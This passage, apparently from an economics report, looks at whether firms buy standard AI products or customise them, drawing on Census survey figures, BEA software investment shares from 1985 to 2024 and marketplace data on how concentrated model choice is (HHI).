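Buying and building can also complement each other. Forman, Hoffreumon and van Zeebroeck (2023), who study this question for AI software, note that research on other innovations has often found that they do. A firm's own technical staff can help it judge outside products and make them work. If the same is true of AI, firms could buy more ready-made products without doing less custom work.

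### What American firms report

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has more recent figures, but they mainly show whether businesses use AI. Until November 2025 the survey asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked whether the business uses AI in "any of its business functions", according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). The later figures therefore include firms that use AI only for tasks such as marketing or accounting.

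Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). That winter, the Bureau also added more detailed questions about changes firms had made to use AI, such as training staff, adjusting workflows and investing in technology. The answers could show how much work AI required, but not necessarily how much customisation, because a firm might need new workflows even for a standard product.

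*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) summarised results from about 117,000 businesses. Among those using AI, 52% used it for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and business development, and 41% for IT. They were least likely to use it in distribution, production and sourcing. Where workers used generative AI, the most common tasks were writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%).

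A general assistant can do most of these tasks with a prompt and perhaps a pasted document. Distribution and sourcing depend much more on a firm's own stock records and contracts. The pattern could therefore mean that firms start where standard products fit best, or that AI is less useful in a warehouse, however well someone adapts it.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by their number of employees. These figures imply that the average firm using AI had roughly twice as many staff as the average firm without it. If large American firms customise AI more often than smaller ones, as large European firms did in 2021, a count of firms will understate how much of the economy relies on customised AI.

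Only about 10% of the businesses the Census Bureau contacted answered the detailed questions. The sample is large, so random error is small, but the figures could be biased if firms interested in AI were more likely to reply.

### Forty years of software investment

Data on older software go back further, and they measure spending instead of the number of firms. *AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond, 2026) explains the three categories of software in American statistics. Prepackaged software is sold off the shelf. Custom software also comes from another business, which adapts it to the customer's needs. Businesses develop own-account software for themselves.

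The shares below come from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025), which lists yearly investment by type.

| Year | Prepackaged | Custom | Own-account | Total investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 21% | 32% | 47% | $24 billion |
| 2000 | 36% | 41% | 23% | $157 billion |
| 2004 | 43% | 35% | 22% | $166 billion |
| 2010 | 35% | 44% | 20% | $226 billion |
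| 2024 | 48% | 38% | 14% | $693 billion |

*Shares may not add up to 100% because of rounding. The totals are not adjusted for inflation.*

Standard products took a larger share of software investment between 1985 and 2024. The share spent on custom software and own-account software, which firms write for themselves, fell from 79% to 52%. The biggest change was in own-account software, which fell from nearly half of investment to about a seventh.

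But the change was slow and sometimes reversed. The prepackaged share fell from 43% to 35% between 2004 and 2010. Software packages had become far more capable by 2024, yet firms still invested $261 billion in custom software and $97 billion in software they developed themselves, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. Together, that was about 19 times as much as in 1985, before adjusting for inflation, while investment in prepackaged software grew about 68-fold.

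Standard software can take a growing share of a market while spending on custom software also grows. The same could happen with AI if better products open up new uses faster than they replace custom work.

The 52% may overstate the share of software that had to be different for each firm. Some custom projects duplicate what another firm has already built, because neither knows about the other or each wants to own its code. Investment figures may also miss software that firms rent by subscription, which is usually standard. But the 52% also leaves out the customisation of prepackaged software, which often needs a lot of work after purchase, such as the year Dell spent on SAP's configuration tables.

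The figures do not separate AI from other software either. Maharaj and colleagues note that customers often get AI through both prepackaged and custom software. From 2021 to 2024, investment in prepackaged software grew by 37%, in own-account software by 27% and in custom software by 23%. These figures show no sign of a general return to custom software in the first years of generative AI, although AI was still a small part of the total for much of that time.

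More generally, *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* warns that datasets on firms' AI measure different things, including in-house building and outsourcing, and can lead to different conclusions. If a company stops writing its own software and hires a consultancy to write it, it moves from "own-account" to "custom" in these figures, even though its needs may be the same.

### Which models firms choose

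The evidence on models is more direct, because some marketplaces record what customers use. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied two of them. One was OpenRouter, which lets software developers reach hundreds of models through one service and handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025. The other was Microsoft's Azure, where the researchers could follow individual firms from July 2023 to June 2025.

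No model led in all 12 categories of use that the researchers examined on OpenRouter, which included programming, translation, law and marketing. Google had the leading model in just over half of them, while programmers preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025. Leading models usually kept their position for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of all use, and none of them had been available in February.

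To measure concentration, Demirer and colleagues used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is one company's share in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal companies score 2,500. Translation scored close to 8,000, about the same as a market where one company has 89% and another has 11%. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. The index for all uses combined was well below the index for most individual categories.

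Suppose programming and translation are equally large uses, and company A has 80% of programming and 20% of translation, while company B has the reverse. Each use has an HHI of 80² + 20² = 6,800. Across both uses, each company has half the market, so the overall HHI is 5,000. The market as a whole looks more divided than either use does alone because different models suit different tasks, even if every customer chooses the same model for a given task.

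Price also divides the market. Developers tended to use more capable models for programming than for translation. They paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation (helping web pages rank higher in search results), but $0.17 for translation. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Yet open-weight models handled only about a quarter of the tokens in December 2025, so buyers must value something the scores don't measure. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the models may differ in reputation, privacy and customer support.

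Other studies also find more competition among model makers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that concentration in language-model services, as measured by the HHI, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized competitors to about five. *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (OECD, 2026) finds that the number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight over a similar period. These findings are not fully independent of the first study, because Du also uses data from OpenRouter and the OECD cites Demirer and colleagues.

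However, more competitors do not necessarily mean more varied needs. If eight companies sold identical models at the same price, customers might split evenly among them, and the HHI would be only 1,250. Yet the market would have almost no fragmentation in the sense used here, because any one of the models could serve nearly every buyer.

### Firms that use several models

On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of the firms that used several put more than 90% of their use on a single model, and Demirer and colleagues think most of these firms were experimenting. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily show that firms increasingly need a particular mix of models.

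Even regular use of several models would not show that a firm has unusual needs. The refund shop might use a cheap model to sort emails and a more expensive one to draft difficult replies, but every other shop could sensibly use the same pair. The shop would be using two models because its tasks differ in difficulty and the models differ in price, and both would still be off-the-shelf products. A firm that replaces an old model with a new one halfway through the month also counts as using two.

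Using a single model is weak evidence that a firm's needs are ordinary. OpenAI's data agent ran on one general model, but its six layers of context were specific to OpenAI. Marketplace data would include the tokens the agent used, but not the work that went into its table descriptions and tests.

Better evidence would come from firms in the same trade that do the same task and pay the same prices. If different models still worked best for different firms, the firms' own needs would be a likely reason. Demirer and colleagues' closest evidence is that people using the same coding application chose different models. These people were doing roughly the same type of work, but they may have had different budgets, habits or programming languages.

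When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, nearly all its users came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the release had little effect on the use of rival models. Some customers evidently preferred Anthropic's models to the alternatives. But most moved to a new standard model almost at once, which would be harder for a firm that had retrained the old one or built its software closely around it.

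The data are clearly biased towards certain customers. OpenRouter's users are mostly app developers and young companies, and programming makes up nearly half of recent use. Azure's customers are probably more established, but OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used there in the period studied. Neither dataset includes models that organisations run on their own computers, such as NYU Langone's, so the organisations with the most specialised needs may be missing.

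In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, an updated article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026) again found that no single model dominated across uses. The article is more tentative about applications, describing the products built on these models as still "in their infancy, except for a few industries", with many start-ups now developing them (quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*).

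It is therefore too early to tell how many applications each trade will need. AI suppliers are spending billions on engineers, which is consistent with this uncertainty, since engineers can meet needs that no finished product yet covers.
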